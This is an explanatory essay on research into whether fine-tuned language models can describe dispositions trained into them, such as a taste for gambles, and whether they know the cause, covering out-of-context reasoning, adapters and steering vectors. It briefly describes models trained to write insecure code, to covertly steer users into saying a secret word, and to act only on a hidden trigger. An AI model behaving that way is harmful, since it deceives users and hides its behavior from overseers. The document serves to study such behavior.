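# Language models that describe their trained dispositions without knowing the cause

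## Knowing a disposition and knowing its cause

Behavioral self-awareness is a large language model's ability to describe accurately a tendency it acquired in training, when the question gives no example or description of that tendency. Betley and colleagues reported this ability in January 2025. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their finding that models that had learned to take the risky option in a series of choices could report, when asked, that they were risky. Such a report describes what the model does. Whether the model can also tell that training caused this behavior, and which training, is a separate question.

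A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, and its behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights through pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each example usually pairs a prompt with a reply, and training shifts the weights to make that reply more probable. Afterwards the model keeps the shifted weights but has no file of past examples to consult.

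A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, so a single reckless answer is not a disposition. A self-report is whatever a model outputs about itself when asked, and it may be false. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that models' direct descriptions of how they would behave hardly predicted their behavior. The experiments on fine-tuned models are narrower. Researchers ask a model to describe one disposition that they trained into it and can check.

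Researchers can fine-tune a model to prefer gambles to sure payments. Every training example offers two options, such as 50 dollars for certain or a coin toss that pays 90 dollars or nothing, and the reply is always the coin toss. (The toss pays 45 dollars on average, so a taste for risk is the natural explanation of the choice.) Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a model in much this way in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. The examples never label the gamble as risky or include questions about the model's character. Yet when someone asks such a model about its predisposition in choosing between lotteries, it can answer "Risk-seeking", an example given in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives a parallel case, a model trained on insecure code that outputs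 "The code I write is insecure".

The training examples leave the trait unnamed, which matters because a model trained to say "I am a risk-taker" might repeat it whether or not it took risks. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) similarly argues that if developers train a model to deny being conscious, its later denial is no evidence about whether it is conscious.

Saying that a model "knows" its disposition need only mean here that its answer is true and depends on the disposition, so that the same model trained instead to take the sure payment would answer differently. A model can have a disposition without knowing it even in this sense. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), fine-tuning raised a model's compliance with a set of constraints from 4% to 90%, while its score for listing those constraints on request fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The failure was specific to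 listing, and the same model's other self-reports were more accurate.

### Out-of-context reasoning

A model that names its taste for risk has drawn a conclusion from training examples that are no longer in its context. The context is the text available to the model when it answers, including the question, any instructions and what it has already written in its reply. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) applies the term when a model reaches a conclusion that takes real reasoning and the reasoning does not appear in the context. Evans gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that first writes "1989" and then names that year's laureate is reasoning in context. If it immediately answers "Camilo José Cela", it has presumably combined the two facts internally.

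An in-context version of the gambling experiment would paste fifty of the model's choices into the prompt and ask what sort of decision-maker made them. A model could infer the answer from those choices, as a stranger could, so a correct answer would be little evidence of self-knowledge. Experiments on behavioral self-awareness leave such material out. The reports are unprompted in the sense that the prompt contains no example of the model's behavior and no description of the trait, although the researchers do ask the model about itself. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) impose this condition in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, where they ask models how harmful they are and class accurate answers as a form of out-of-context reasoning.

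The early experiments used traits that were not the model's own. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model released in 2020, on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots. One of them, Pangolin, was described as answering in German. The training data included no German answers by Pangolin. At test time the researchers gave the model Pangolin's name and an ordinary question in English, and counted a reply in German as a success.

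This failed at first. With 300 identical copies of each description, accuracy across the seven chatbots reached at most 6%, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. Accuracy rose to 17% when each description appeared in 300 different paraphrases. In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only an alias, such as the company behind the chatbot, so the model had to combine two documents, and the best score was 9%. Although these scores are low, GPT-3 answered one prompt in the harder version in German most of the time, which is difficult to explain without out-of-context reasoning. Evans notes that GPT-3 is much weaker than recent models at combining facts in this way, and he now recommends the 2023 papers for their designs and concepts.

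In the Pangolin experiment, the model learned a behavior from a statement. Self-report requires something closer to the reverse, where the model must infer a statement from many examples, none of which contains it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots*. They gave Paris the codename "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on its distances and compass directions from known cities, such as 16,900 km from Sydney. They used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, and they added noise to the distances so that the model could not match a memorized figure. No single distance identifies Paris, but several together do, because circles drawn around the known cities at those distances cross in one place. They did the same with four other cities. When asked which city a codename stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average.

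The general design starts with a hidden fact, *z*. One procedure generates training documents from *z*, each giving partial evidence for it. Another generates test questions that look quite different from the documents and that a model can answer well only if it has learned *z*. For the codenamed city, *z* is the city's identity. For the gambling model, *z* is the preference for gambles, the documents are individual choices, and a test question might be whether the model prefers risk or safety.

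A model can combine many pieces of weak evidence in this way. In another task, GPT-3.5 saw only individual tosses of a biased coin. It takes at least 122 tosses to distinguish a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with 90% confidence. The models' answers were not very accurate in absolute terms, but Treutlein and colleagues could use the probabilities they assigned to sort 22 of 24 fine-tuned models correctly.

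However, a codename gives the model something to attach its conclusion to, and the gambling examples have no such label. The closer precedent is a task in which each document showed inputs and outputs of one of two unnamed arithmetic functions. The models identified the right pair of functions more often than a baseline would, but performed poorly in absolute terms. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes similarly uneven results for simple orderings. Models that saw a < b and b < c only in training mostly beat chance on questions such as whether a < c, but were not consistent.

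Treutlein and colleagues also placed up to 200 of the training documents in the prompt, and GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities. They infer that the fine-tuned models probably learn the hidden value during fine-tuning, rather than recalling examples and reasoning from them when questioned. If they are right, a model could use the conclusion without being able to identify the examples that led to it.

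Self-report requires a further step beyond these experiments, which is that the model must apply a description to itself. Pangolin is a character and City 50337 is a place, whereas "risk-seeking" has to describe the model giving the answer. Berglund and colleagues illustrate the difference with an amnesiac Brad Pitt who reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication. He does not look for the medication, because he does not know that he is Brad Pitt. A model might likewise have accurate information about models of its kind and fail to apply it to itself.

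### Four claims about one model

Even if the gambling model accurately describes its preference for risk, any claims it makes about where that preference came from need different evidence.

| Claim | What the gambling model would say | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition claim | "I tend to choose gambles over sure payments." | Across new choices, the model reliably favors the gamble. |
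| Change claim | "Someone altered me, and I did not always choose gambles." | Further training or some other intervention changed an earlier version that favored gambles less. |
| Content claim | "My training examples showed choices between a gamble and a sure payment, and the gamble always won." | The fine-tuning set contained examples of this kind. |
| Causal claim | "That training is why I choose gambles." | Without those examples, and with all else equal, the model would not favor gambles. |

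Anyone can check the disposition claim by offering the model new choices, without knowing its past. Checking the change claim also requires the earlier version of the model, and checking the content claim requires the training set. The causal claim is harder to check because it concerns a training run without the examples, which usually never took place.

Researchers can sometimes carry out that missing run, as Berglund and colleagues did for the German-speaking chatbot. They fine-tuned two versions of a small model on the chatbot descriptions, leaving out every description of Pangolin for one of them. Both versions then went through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, on a task that gave a small reward for positive film reviews and a much larger one for replies in German. After 500 steps, the version that had seen the Pangolin descriptions replied in German 88%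 of the time, while the other never discovered the larger reward. This is good evidence that the descriptions made the difference, but it depends on comparing two models, and a model answering a question about itself has no second version to compare.

The disposition claim can be true while any of the others is false. If a model has favored gambles since pretraining, "risk-seeking" describes it accurately but the change claim is wrong. Developers might instead have altered it in another way, such as by fine-tuning it on documents that describe it as a gambler and contain no choices. The Pangolin result suggests that descriptions alone can sometimes produce a behavior, so the content of the training cannot be inferred from the disposition. Even a model that correctly stated what was in its training set could be wrong about the cause, if it already favored gambles before that training or if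 other material in the set caused the preference.

A model's true claim about its own training may still be a guess. Pretraining text includes many accounts of how developers train language models, so a model that can report an unusual preference for gambles might infer that somebody trained it to have one. That inference could well be right even if the model has no access to its training history.

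The wording of the question therefore affects how much the model has to report. Bozoukov and colleagues ask their model whether it prefers risk or safety, which requires it to report only the disposition. In another question, they tell the model that they have fine-tuned it to behave in a particular way when choosing between two lotteries, and ask which way. This question still counts as unprompted because it does not describe the trait. But it already contains the change claim and part of the content claim, so the one-word answer "risky" adds only the disposition. Researchers can also train a model to make the change claim. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) cites a method that teaches a fine-tuned model to describe how its behavior has changed.

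People often know that they have a trait without knowing what caused it. A woman may know that she is timid. She lets others speak first, dreads telephone calls, and has turned down jobs that she wanted. She may not know whether her timidity comes from her upbringing, her genes or some episode she has forgotten. She may even sincerely give a wrong explanation and still know that she is timid.

In *Knowing Yourself*, the philosopher Cassam explains how people come to know their traits, using the example of a fastidious man called Woody. Woody feels dismay when he pictures his teenagers' bedrooms, and he wants to put things right when he remembers an untidy desk. He infers what he cares about from these reactions, and then infers from what he cares about that he is fastidious. This evidence is about what he is like now, and he could have all of it without knowing how he became fastidious.

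Philosophers disagree about how much special access people have to explanations of themselves. In *Knowing Our Reasons*, Keeling (2018) argues against what she describes as the orthodox view, that we may have special access to which attitudes we hold but not to why we hold them. But a person's reasons for an attitude or action differ from the history of a character trait. The timid woman could know exactly why she declined a particular job and still not know what made her timid.

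Unlike the gambling model, she can remember earlier occasions and look for the start of the pattern. The model's prompt contains none of its past choices, and if Treutlein and colleagues are right about how such learning works, the model probably does not recall its training examples when it answers.

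## Experiments in which fine-tuned models describe their own choices

Most experiments on behavioral self-awareness follow the design Betley and colleagues introduced. Researchers choose a trait, build training examples that show the trait but never name it, fine-tune a model on them, and then question the model about itself in a new conversation. Because they chose the trait, they know which answer would be accurate. A trait the model already had would be less suitable, since the model might simply repeat a sentence from its training text. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "GPT-4o is risk-seeking".

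The trained trait has to show in behavior, and it helps if the trait has an opposite. In their version of the gambling experiment, Wang and colleagues trained some copies of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to take the risky option and others to take the safe one. If a risk-seeking copy and a cautious copy give opposite answers to the same question, the difference must come from the fine-tuning. If they had trained only risk-seeking models, every copy of Gemma might answer "risk" whatever its training. Plunkett and colleagues report that Betley and colleagues also trained models in both directions.

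The intended trait should be the simplest thing the training examples have in common. Wang and colleagues used a variety of artificial scenarios, which matters because a model may learn something other than that trait. If the gamble always came second in the list, for instance, a model could learn to pick the second option and would have no preference for risk to report.

Researchers often fine-tune a model by training a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, while leaving the original weights frozen. They then need to give the model new choices of the same kind to check that it has learned the behavior, because a wrong self-report could otherwise mean that the training had failed. A model can also learn a behavior but describe it poorly. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to gamble only if the prompt contained a certain trigger, it chose correctly on almost all new prompts but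 did worse than the untuned model on questions about this habit.

The last step is to ask about the trait in several formats, such as a one-word answer, a rating from 0 to 100 or a choice from a list. A model that has only become more likely to output the word "risk" might answer a one-word question correctly, but that would not explain a high rating on a scale. Some formats are also easier to guess correctly than others.

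### Risk, insecure code and a secret word

In November 2025, Bozoukov and colleagues repeated three of Betley and colleagues' tasks on open models. The scores below show the share of answers they classified as self-aware. They are for models with LoRA adapters on every layer, the most extensive fine-tuning they tried.

| Task | Model | What the training teaches | One of the questions | Share of self-aware answers |
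|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky economic decisions | Gemma-2-9B | Taking a large but uncertain reward over a smaller certain one | What are your risk predispositions, from 0 to 100? | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | Writing software with security flaws | Is the code you write vulnerable? | 0.82 |
| Make Me Say, "ring" | Gemma-2-27B | Steering the user toward saying "ring" | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 0.72 |
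| Make Me Say, "spring" | Gemma-2-27B | Steering the user toward saying "spring" | Give the title of a film that contains the word. | 0.68 |

The risk questions are the most direct. Two of them, the choice between risk and safety and the question that mentions fine-tuning, call for a one-word answer. Another calls for the rating in the table, which runs from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking).

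In the code task, the model learns to write programs with flaws such as memory leaks, where a program keeps claiming memory and never releases it. Researchers then ask the model whether its code is secure or insecure, how secure it is from 0 to 100, and whether it is vulnerable. This seems harder than the risk task, where every prompt shows the gamble next to the sure payment. To describe its code as insecure, the model has to represent the flaws as flaws. Related experiments on code have had mixed results. Vaugrante and colleagues found weaker and less consistent shifts in self-assessment after training on code than after training on harmful trivia answers, and *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) suggests that insecure-code training may change behavior without much changing self-description.

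Make Me Say is a conversation game from OpenAI's evaluation suite. One player, the manipulator, has a secret word and tries to get the other player to say it. A manipulator whose word is "ring" might ask about wedding plans. In the version that the UK AI Security Institute describes in *MakeMeSay*, a second AI system plays the human and the conversation lasts up to 30 turns by default. The manipulator must not say the word first, and wins if the other player says it and cannot work out afterwards what the word was. The game is fairly hard for a model without special training, and GPT-4o won 7 of 20 games in this version.

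Bozoukov and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-27B to play the manipulator, who tries to get the other player to say a particular word. The word was the same in every game. The rules forbid the manipulator from saying it first, so to name its goal the model has to reveal something the game requires it to withhold. All but one of the question types ask what word the model wants the user to say, and they differ in the form the answer must take. The model may have to choose from a list, write a dictionary definition, describe a situation in which the word would come up, or name a film.

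These questions give quite different evidence. A model guessing at random from the list of ten words would be right a tenth of the time. A correct definition is much harder to produce by luck, because nothing in that prompt narrows down the answer. The remaining question type tells the model that the user has said "Ring" and asks how the model feels. Because the prompt supplies the word, an answer such as "happy" is informative only if the model answers differently for other words.

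The scores are weakened as evidence because most of the risk and code questions ask for a single word, and the tables give no rate for the untuned models. An untuned chat model would probably answer "safety" and "secure", in which case 1.00 and 0.82 reflect a large change. The nearest substitute for the missing rate comes from a test in which Bozoukov and colleagues shifted a model's activations with a steering vector trained on the wrong task. About 10% of answers about risk counted as self-aware with the code vector, and about 20% of answers about code did with the risk vector. This suggests that the usual rate of such answers is low, although a model with an irrelevant vector added is not the same as an untuned one. There is no similar figure for the secret words.

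The tables also omit how often the tuned models gambled or wrote flawed code, so a reader cannot compare the descriptions with the behavior. They lack results for models trained in the opposite direction, which would show whether the answers change with the training. Because each task used a different model and different questions, the gap between 1.00 for risk and 0.68 for "spring" does not establish that models describe their taste for risk more accurately than their secret goals.

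Even with these gaps filled, a one-word answer could not show whether a model can report how strong its preferences are, because "risk" is equally correct for a model that always gambles and for one that gambles slightly more often than not. To test this, researchers need a more detailed trait and a way to measure it in the model's choices.

### Preferences stated as numbers

Plunkett and colleagues built such a test by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini random numerical preferences. They invented 100 decision-makers, most with familiar names, and gave each a different kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between two condos, and Thor between two refrigerators. For each kind of decision, the options differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute, where a negative weight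 means that the character prefers less of that attribute.

The weights determine every choice. Each attribute's value is first put on a common scale, and the character then takes whichever option *o* has the higher total

U(o) = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + w₃o₃ + w₄o₄ + w₅o₅,

where *w* stands for the weights and *o₁* to *o₅* for the option's values. Suppose, with only two attributes, that Macbeth gives quietness a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40. A condo that scores 0.9 for quietness and 0.5 for area gets 72 − 20 = 52. One that scores 0.4 and 0.1 gets 32 − 4 = 28, so Macbeth takes the first. The training data contained 50 such choices for each character, 5,000 in all, and never the weights.

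The researchers then had each model make 50 new choices for every character, each choice in a separate conversation. They estimated the weights the model was actually using with logistic regression, which finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect positive one.)

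For the self-report, the researchers showed each model a similar pair of options and asked it to state, from −100 to 100, how heavily it weighted each attribute, without giving its decision. The conversation included none of its earlier choices. The researchers averaged ten reports for each character and compared them with the weights estimated from the model's behavior, because an accurate self-report should match the weights the model learned, even if those were not the intended ones.

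The models' reports correlated with the weights they used at 0.54 for GPT-4o (95% interval 0.47 to 0.62) and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini (0.42 to 0.59). The reports accounted for about 29% and 25% of the variation in those weights, so they were informative but far from exact.

Common sense is unlikely to explain the result, because the random draw was as likely to make Macbeth want a small condo with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings. However, fine-tuning may have left some of a model's original preferences in place, and a sensible guess could match those. Plunkett and colleagues tested this by putting the same questions to the original models. The original models' answers correlated with the tuned models' weights at only 0.10 for GPT-4o and −0.01 for GPT-4o-mini. This comparison with untuned models, which the replication by Bozoukov and colleagues lacks, makes the result considerably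 stronger.

Further training made the reports more accurate. The researchers fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the characters, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Plunkett and colleagues put the highest correlation observed in people at about 0.80.

Plunkett and colleagues also tested the models on 100 characters that were not in the training, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. Training on reports about the original characters raised the correlations for these new characters from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. They take this as evidence that the training improves self-description more generally. But the researchers had not randomized these preferences, so a model could do well by guessing what Valjean would sensibly want in a cereal, and the training may have taught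 it to express such guesses better on the scale. The results for the random preferences are more convincing evidence of a general improvement.

### When accurate reports appear

A model can learn a preference without being able to report it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on five models from the open Qwen3 family, ranging from 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. All five learned the intended preferences, with correlations of about 0.9 between those preferences and the models' behavior. When the researchers trained every layer, only the 32-billion-weight model began to accurately report what it had learned.

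After fine-tuning, the 4-billion and 8-billion parameter models' reports correlated negatively with their behavior. Such a model might consistently choose quiet hotels but report that it dislikes quiet. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this. The result shows that a model can acquire a disposition and describe something closer to its opposite, even though its training contained no such description.

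The 32-billion-parameter model learned to make the intended choices before it could describe them accurately. It was trained only on choices, using settings the researchers had tuned for their main experiments. At checkpoint 1000, a copy saved early in training, its choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was about 0.25. By checkpoint 3000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, respectively.

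A typical run would probably score lower than that 0.83, because Atkinson and colleagues tried 15 combinations of training settings and kept the one with the best average of two scores, one of which was the accuracy of the reports. The run shows that training on choices can produce accurate reports, but it is weaker evidence of how often this happens. In a similar search on Gemma 4, only runs with the 31-billion-parameter model combined good choices with accurate reports. Other runs in which the model learned to choose well had report correlations of 0.3 or below. Gemma's reports also did not show the late improvement; they either improved along with the choices or stayed poor.

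When Atkinson and colleagues let the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reason in writing before it answered, its reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training, with no early collapse. This result comes from one run. Letting the model reason first also changes the test, because the prompt contains a pair of options. The model could choose between them in its written reasoning and then infer the weights it reports from that choice, using evidence in the context.

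Researchers differ on what accurate reports imply. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* holds that Betley and colleagues' result requires models to use privileged access to their own internals. Plunkett and colleagues allow that a model may have such access, but also that training on risky choices may separately teach it to describe itself as risk-seeking. The description would then be accurate because the same training produced both the description and the preference, not because the model had consulted its preferences. Plunkett and colleagues do not rule this out for their own results either. Reports would correlate with choices under either explanation, so a correlation cannot show which is correct.

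### Many characters in one model

Each model in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment learned preferences for 100 characters. It could not have reported them accurately by always giving the same description of itself, because an answer that fitted Macbeth's preferences about condos would usually be wrong for Thor's preferences about refrigerators. So a model can learn many separate policies and report the one that fits the prompt.

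This does not quite show that the model assigns the policies to the characters. Only Macbeth chose between condos, so the model could have identified the right weights from the word "condo" and ignored his name. A stricter test would give Macbeth and Thor opposite tastes in the same condos and ask for each character's weights. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that models may adopt separate "self-aware personas" in different contexts, but they base this on differences in how training on risk and training on code affected the model internally, and their experiment did not use different characters.

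The characters also make these reports less directly about the model. The prompts tell the model to make hypothetical decisions on behalf of others and to imagine being one of those people. The name or the type of decision serves as a label, much as the codename for Paris did, whereas the question in the gambling task is about the model's own preference. A model could therefore state Macbeth's weights accurately without having a similar preference when it answers as itself.

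## What fine-tuning changes inside the model

To investigate whether a model uses its preferences when it reports them, researchers can examine what fine-tuning adds to its internal computation. For the gambling task, this addition is surprisingly simple.

### Adapters and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a vector of several thousand numbers, called its activation, which has a length and a direction. Much of this research relies on the hypothesis, described in *Why Steering Works* (2026), that abstract concepts correspond approximately to directions, or small sets of directions, in a model's activations.

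Much of the work in a layer consists of multiplying an input *x* by a matrix of weights *W*. A LoRA adapter leaves *W* as it was and changes the output *h* to

h = (W + (α/r)BA)x.

Training adjusts only the two small matrices *A* and *B*, while α is a fixed number that sets how strongly the adapter acts. If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns. The adapter's rank, *r*, is much smaller than *d* or *k*. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning would adjust 16 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter would adjust 8,000.

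The adapter adds (α/r)BAx to the layer's usual output. Multiplying the input *x* by *A* gives *r* numbers, which set how much of each column of *B* goes into the sum. At rank 64, the adapter can move the activation in any combination of 64 directions. At rank 1, *B* has a single column, so the adapter can only move the activation along one line, though how far and which way still depend on the input.

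A steering vector *v* is simpler because it adds the same push for every input, making the output Wx + v. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on image generation, describes a rank-1 adapter as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. This difference matters for self-report because an adapter could in principle push toward risk only when the prompt contains two lotteries, while a steering vector pushes just as hard when someone asks the model about its character.

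### The direction the adapter adds

Wang and colleagues put a rank-64 adapter in a single layer of Gemma 3 12B. For the risk task, layer 22 worked best, and an adapter there produced self-reports about as accurate as those from a model with adapters in every layer. The researchers then ran two texts through the fine-tuned model, an example from the training set and a passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet before Trafalgar. They calculated the vector that the adapter added at each of the last 20 tokens of each text.

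They compared these 40 vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions. Almost all of the 780 pairs had a similarity close to 1 or −1. The adapter used practically only one of its 64 available directions, even on a passage of naval history.

This comparison does not show that the adapter acts as a steering vector, because it ignores the vectors' sign and length. The adapter could have pushed strongly on one text and weakly on the other, or in opposite directions. To test whether adding a constant vector is enough, researchers have to replace the adapter with one.

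Wang and colleagues trained a steering vector from scratch. They started with a random vector of length 1, added it in one layer at the last token before the model's answer, and adjusted it until the model made the intended choices. They changed nothing else in the model. When asked about risk, the steered model answered at least as accurately as the models with adapters. The training data contained only choices, so whatever the vector did to make the model gamble also made it describe itself as risk-seeking.

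They also extracted a direction from an adapter, either by averaging the vectors it had added or by taking their first principal component (the line along which they mainly lie). Their published test of these vectors uses a different task, in which the model learns a codenamed function such as 3x + 2 from its inputs and outputs and must then describe it. With the vectors, the model could describe the function, but less reliably than with the adapter. Bozoukov and colleagues ran the corresponding test for risk. When they added an extracted direction to Gemma-2-9B, all of its answers counted as self-aware.

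Researchers can interpret a direction by multiplying it by the matrix that a model uses at the end of its computation to score next tokens. Wang and colleagues did this for the model they had trained to take the safe option. The ten highest-scoring tokens included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and words for reducing or lowering in Chinese, Kannada and Russian, as well as the seemingly unrelated "clarinet". They found related words for both risk and safety at many of the layers they checked, although the vectors they had trained directly were harder to interpret. The top tokens for a vector that stood for the codenamed city Tokyo, such as "engender", had no apparent connection with the city. This method therefore supports a link with an existing concept for risk and safety, but not for every task.

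### Smaller adapters and other tasks

Bozoukov and colleagues asked how little fine-tuning is enough for accurate self-report. On the same three tasks as before, they trained rank-1 adapters in one layer, extracted directions from adapters, and trained steering vectors directly. The table shows the share of answers that counted as self-aware.

| What the researchers added | Risk | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
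|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Extracted direction | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Steering vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

For risk and code, the rank-1 adapter did as well as adapters on every layer. It did somewhat worse on the secret words, where the larger adapters had scored 0.72 and 0.68. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that this is because the conversation game involves more complex language and behavior than the other tasks. They also report only the best layer for each task, which makes the small adapter look slightly better. Their directly trained steering vectors matched or beat the rank-1 adapter on all four measures, and the extracted directions came close, with the largest drop on code.

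If a single vector works on every task because fine-tuning switches on a general capacity for self-examination, the vectors for different tasks should resemble each other. Bozoukov and colleagues tested this by training separate copies of Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B on risk and on code, obtaining three vectors for each task, and comparing every risk vector with every code vector. The nine cosine similarities ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. When they removed the part of each risk vector that lay along a code vector, the model still gave self-aware answers about risk 92% to 100% of the time. When they did the reverse, the score for code was 0.82 to 0.87.

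The vectors also transferred poorly between tasks. When a model was given another task's vector, only 10% to 22% of its answers counted as self-aware. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that the representations are specific to each domain. For example, a vector that makes a model describe its code as insecure does not help it report its attitude to gambling.

The transfer test is better evidence than the low cosine similarities that the model uses different concepts for risk and code. When Wang and colleagues retrained steering vectors on the same function with new random seeds (different random starting points), the vectors had low similarity to one another, although they served the same purpose. The risk and code vectors could therefore have low similarity even if the model used the same concept for both. The transfer test avoids this problem because it measures what the vectors do.

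### One cause for the choices and the words

Wang and colleagues propose what they call a "fuzzy hypothesis" to explain these results. Before fine-tuning, the model has an internal representation of risk-taking, learned from text about gamblers, investors and cautious people. Some parts of the model use this representation when choosing between options, and others use it when describing someone's character. Training on gambles favors any change that makes the risky option more probable, and pushing the activations toward the existing representation of risk is an easy change to find. The same push also makes "risk" the more probable answer when someone asks the model whether it prefers risk or safety.

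On this account, the model's self-report is accurate because the same shift affects both the report and the model's choices. The model does not need to remember its training examples, observe its choices or predict what it would choose. This common cause would also explain why the reports appear without any training in self-description.

There is good evidence that a vector trained only on choices changes the model's self-description, and that an extracted direction can do the same. The adapter's vectors on the training example and on the Trafalgar passage are similar, which shows that it pushes along much the same line even on text unrelated to gambling.

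The claim that the vector moves the model toward a concept it already had is an inference. The word lists support it for risk and safety. But vectors for the same function differed between seeds, and from the expected vector, which is the average activation for the real function minus the average for its codename. Either the model represents such a function in several separate ways, or many different vectors can produce the same result later in the model. Either way, the idea that training finds a single direction is too simple for that task.

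The claim that ordinary fine-tuning works this way is also an inference. Adding a vector shows that one direction is enough to produce the report. To show that a fine-tuned model's report depends on that direction, researchers would have to remove it from the model and see whether the report disappears. Bozoukov and colleagues removed only the other task's directions. A model with adapters on every layer may also have learned something more complicated. In the function and city tasks, Wang and colleagues found that a single-layer adapter produced out-of-context reasoning but adapters on all layers produced almost none, probably because they overfitted more.

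*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that no single concept of risk drives both choices and descriptions. The researchers studied four open chat models, none fine-tuned to take risks. Each model answered two personality questionnaires and played two games, in which it turned over cards or pumped up a balloon to increase a reward it could lose. The researchers constructed steering vectors in nine ways and compared each one's effect on the model's play and answers with that of random vectors of the same strength.

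Vectors based on the models' own decisions in the games had a large effect on play in every test, with a median 42 times the standard deviation of the random vectors' effects. Their median effect on self-report was 1.8 times that standard deviation, within the range the researchers counted as noise. Vectors based on descriptions of risk-takers, or on broad personality profiles, clearly changed self-report in 31 of 40 tests but did not clearly change play in any. Vectors based on instructions to take risks in a particular game changed both play and self-report, but only 32% of their effect on play remained after the researchers removed superficial cues, such as a tendency toward larger numbers.

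If one existing concept of risk controlled both how the model plays and how it describes itself, a vector that made its play riskier should also have changed its self-description. Kocielnik and colleagues combined two vectors to move reported and actual risk-taking in opposite directions, which worked in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model. They suggest that fine-tuning on risky choices may strengthen a connection that is weak beforehand. The common cause would then be partly a product of the training, not just a concept the model already had.

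Another possibility is that their vectors were too narrow. A vector based on decisions in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other, so it may have encoded something like "turn over more cards". Wang and colleagues' vectors had to fit choices in many scenarios, so they are more likely to have encoded a general push toward risk. The common-cause explanation is therefore plausible for models fine-tuned on varied examples, but a vector that makes a model take risks will not necessarily make it say that it takes them.

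Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, argue that the direction behind a learned behavior is not guaranteed to influence a chat model's self-reports, because developers have already trained these models extensively to describe themselves as helpful and harmless. This is a particular concern for behaviors that appear only after a trigger, because the model may not be exhibiting them when asked about them.

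### Whether such a report is self-knowledge

If the common-cause explanation is right, a fine-tuned model answers "risk-seeking" because a vector pushes it toward both gambles and words about gambling. Whether that answer shows self-knowledge depends on how much the term requires, and it may not if the model must have examined itself to give it.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose that a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. This definition does not require the model to be conscious or to have access to itself that nobody else could have.

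In one of their two examples from Google's Gemini models, Comșa and Shanahan asked for a short poem about elephants and a description of the creative process. Gemini claimed, among other things, to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. They regard the whole description as an imitation of how human writers talk, with no relevant connection to how the model produced the poem.

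The other example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. They asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding for love and answered "high". They count the report as introspection because the temperature affected the sentence and the model reached its answer by reasoning about that sentence.

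The gambling model's self-report has the kind of causal link the definition requires. Adding the vector changes the model's answer, and models trained toward safety give the opposite answer. It is less clear whether the self-report describes the state that causes it. If the model's preference for gambles is whatever inside it produces the gambling, then the vector is at least a large part of that preference, and the self-report meets the definition. If the preference is instead the pattern in the model's choices, then the preference and the self-report have a common cause, and neither causes the other.

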